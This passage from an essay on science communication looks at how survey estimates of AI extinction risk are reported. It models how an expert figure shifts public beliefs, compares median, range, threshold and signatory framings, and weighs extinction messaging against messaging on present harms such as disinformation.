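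An accurate message can also become inaccurate when other people repeat it. Gizmodo turned the 2023 survey's median into a single forecast, "a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The article quoted the researchers' warning that their respondents' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth", but a reader who remembered only the opening line would not know how much AI researchers agree.

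### How an accurate number can lower concern

A simple model shows why a correct message could make people less worried. Suppose that someone who hears an expert estimate takes a weighted average of it and her own:

new estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × expert estimate

Here *w* is the weight she gives the experts, from 0 (she ignores them) to 1 (she adopts their number). Rearranging gives

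change = *w* × (expert estimate − own estimate)

Her estimate rises only if the experts' number is higher than her own.

In June 2023, the median American put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 15%, while the most common answer was about 1%. The median researcher that year said 5%. If both Americans give the experts a weight of 0.3, the results are

0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 5% = 12%

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.2%

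The message makes the typical American less worried and the sceptic slightly more worried.

Newer expert figures are higher. Portfolio reported that researchers' answers to the general question in December 2024 had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The Czech press reported almost identical figures for three wordings of the question combined, so combining the wordings does not explain why the median was higher than in 2023.

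| Own estimate | After hearing "5%" (median, 2023) | After hearing "10%" (median, 2024) | After hearing "18.3%" (mean, 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2% | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| 15% | 12% | 13.5% | 16% |
| 26% | 19.7% | 21.2% | 23.7% |
| 50% | 36.5% | 38% | 40.5% |

Americans' own estimates had a mean of 26% in June 2023. If everyone gives the experts the same weight, that mean would change as the 26% row shows. It would fall after any of the three messages, even the one with the highest number.

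The weight of 0.3 is an assumption. A different weight would change the size of each shift but not its direction, as long as everyone used the same one. If sceptics listened to experts and worried people ignored them, average concern would rise. The model also compares answers to two different questions. The public estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, while researchers estimated the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment with no deadline. An expert figure for the public's question would probably be lower and would reduce public estimates further. The public figures are from 2023, and people's estimates may have changed since.

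The model's main weakness is that it equates concern with probability. A woman who vaguely guessed 15% may never have taken the possibility seriously. If she learns that AI researchers say 10%, her estimate might fall while her worry rises, because the danger now seems real. Shendruk (2026) makes a related point in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, where she says she thinks Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to "an otherwise wild claim". Telling people what share of researchers see a serious risk could also have a different effect from telling them what probabilities researchers give. Someone who thought that one researcher in ten saw a serious risk might be alarmed to learn that it was one in two.

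A lower estimate could itself be dangerous if people relaxed because of it. Another of Hanania's readers suggested that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. Suppose a researcher thinks extinction has a 1% chance with strict rules and a 21% chance without them, and considers strict rules 80% likely. Her overall estimate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

If voters opposed strict rules because of her 5% estimate, they would face the 21% risk. None of the usual messages includes the policies the experts were assuming.

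### Four true messages

Every message in the table below is accurate, but each could give readers a different impression of the same experts. In the first three messages, "the risk" means extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

| Type of message | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Median | "The median AI researcher put the risk at 10%" | How widely researchers disagree, and that the number is a guess |
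| Range | "Researchers' estimates of the risk run from 0% to 100%" | Where most of the estimates are |
| Share above a threshold | "51% of researchers gave the risk at least a 10% chance" | How low the other 49% went, and why the threshold is 10% |
| List of signatories | "Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others say that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority" | How many experts declined or never saw the text, and how likely the signatories think extinction is |

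The range is the least informative, because two people with extreme views can produce it. The middle half of the answers, from 1% to 25%, better shows how much researchers disagree. Raising the threshold in the third message to 25% would cut the share to 26%. The first three messages also need a date and a reminder that most researchers who received the survey did not answer.

Lists of names are more vivid, and their organisers can be open about how they chose the people on them. In September 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about half, and another, Neel Nanda, put it at 10% or more. Smartmania reports that Palisade acknowledged that it had found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely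 to accept, and that safety staff were overrepresented. Viewers who read this have less reason to mistake the 12 for a cross-section of the industry.

There is little direct evidence on how admitting disagreement affects trust. Aklin and Urpelainen found that reading about dissent reduced support for environmental policy, but support for a policy isn't the same as trust in scientists. Landrum and Slater warn that even when told 97% of experts agree, people may wonder what the other 3% know, and some may admire the dissenters as modern Galileos. Emphasising agreement can also damage trust. In a study by Cook and Lewandowsky, Americans who strongly supported free markets trusted climate scientists less after reading a consensus message.

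Admitting disagreement about AI would therefore probably lose a campaign some support, but nobody has shown that it would make people trust researchers less. Hiding the disagreement seems riskier. An opponent can rebut "experts agree" by naming one famous sceptic, such as Yann LeCun, and the public already trusts AI scientists less than climate scientists. A safer message might be: "In a 2024 survey, about half of the AI researchers who replied put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more, while about a quarter put it at 1% or less." This is long for a poster, but sceptics and worried researchers could both accept it as accurate.

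Landrum and Slater would rather describe how scientists reached a conclusion than count the people who accept it. For instance, when Bolsen and Druckman told people about a climate report written by 300 scientists and reviewed by outside bodies, more people said that most scientists agreed. A similar message about genetically modified food did not change people's estimates of the share of scientists who agreed. For AI, this approach would mean explaining why some researchers are worried and others aren't. Readers could then judge the reasons, but they could no longer simply rely on expert agreement, which is what makes consensus messages attractive.

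### When "experts agree" becomes misleading

Landrum and colleagues asked people what percentage of scientists would have to agree before there was a consensus. Answers varied widely, but the average was 62%. By that standard, AI researchers have a consensus that society should do more safety research (72%) and that the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment is at least 1% (about 75%). They have no consensus that the chance is at least 10% (51%).

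The claim that "experts agree that AI could cause human extinction" is defensible if "could" means a chance of 1% or more. But many people will take it to mean a much higher chance. A campaigner who chooses the sentence for that reason is misleading people, even though the sentence is true. A sceptic also misleads people by citing the 3% who named existential risk as their greatest worry as if the other 97% had dismissed it. Campaigners could guard against this by choosing the claim and the threshold before testing which version alarms people most, and by publishing the result even if it is reassuring.

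It is also uncertain how much a campaign for new rules would gain from raising fear of extinction. In the Politico poll of September 2026, 48% of Americans wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue, according to The Blaze. Only 37% thought that AI posed a significant risk of destroying humanity or would almost certainly do so, so at least 11% of respondents wanted a pause without seeing a risk that high.

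### Extinction, present harms or both

Some people who favour talking about extinction think the public has a right to know what AI developers believe about their own product. According to International Business Times, Coxon says that executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, people would want to know whether or not experts as a whole agree, just as patients would want to hear about the private doubts of a drug company's scientists. But his account of private conversations can't show how many people in the industry share the fear, which an anonymous survey of AI company staff could measure.

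Others think messages about extinction mislead people however carefully campaigners word them. Shendruk objects that no data support the probabilities and that they distract from what is really going on. O'Donovan and colleagues want researchers' diversity of views "nurtured and made public", and want policymakers to work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. The fear of distraction has little experimental support, since Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of it. The complaint about false precision is harder to answer, because even if a campaigner explains that 10% is a guess, people may remember only the number.

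Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously but think it is a poor subject for a public campaign. Besides citing their message test, they argue that people defend themselves against reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives. Much of the evidence for this comes from other subjects, such as advertising and conversations about cancer care, so they are inferring that people react to news about AI in the same way.

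Their strategy also raises a question of honesty. A campaigner who fears extinction but talks about jobs is being honest if the policy she wants would protect jobs. If the policy would only prevent an AI takeover, she is asking people to support it for a reason that isn't hers.

A consensus message would have much firmer support on some present harms. In the December 2024 survey, 83% of respondents thought that AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, according to Portfolio. Only 46% said the same about powerful AI with badly set goals. But a message about these present harms may change little, because O'Donovan and colleagues found that AI researchers and the British public had the same top three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.
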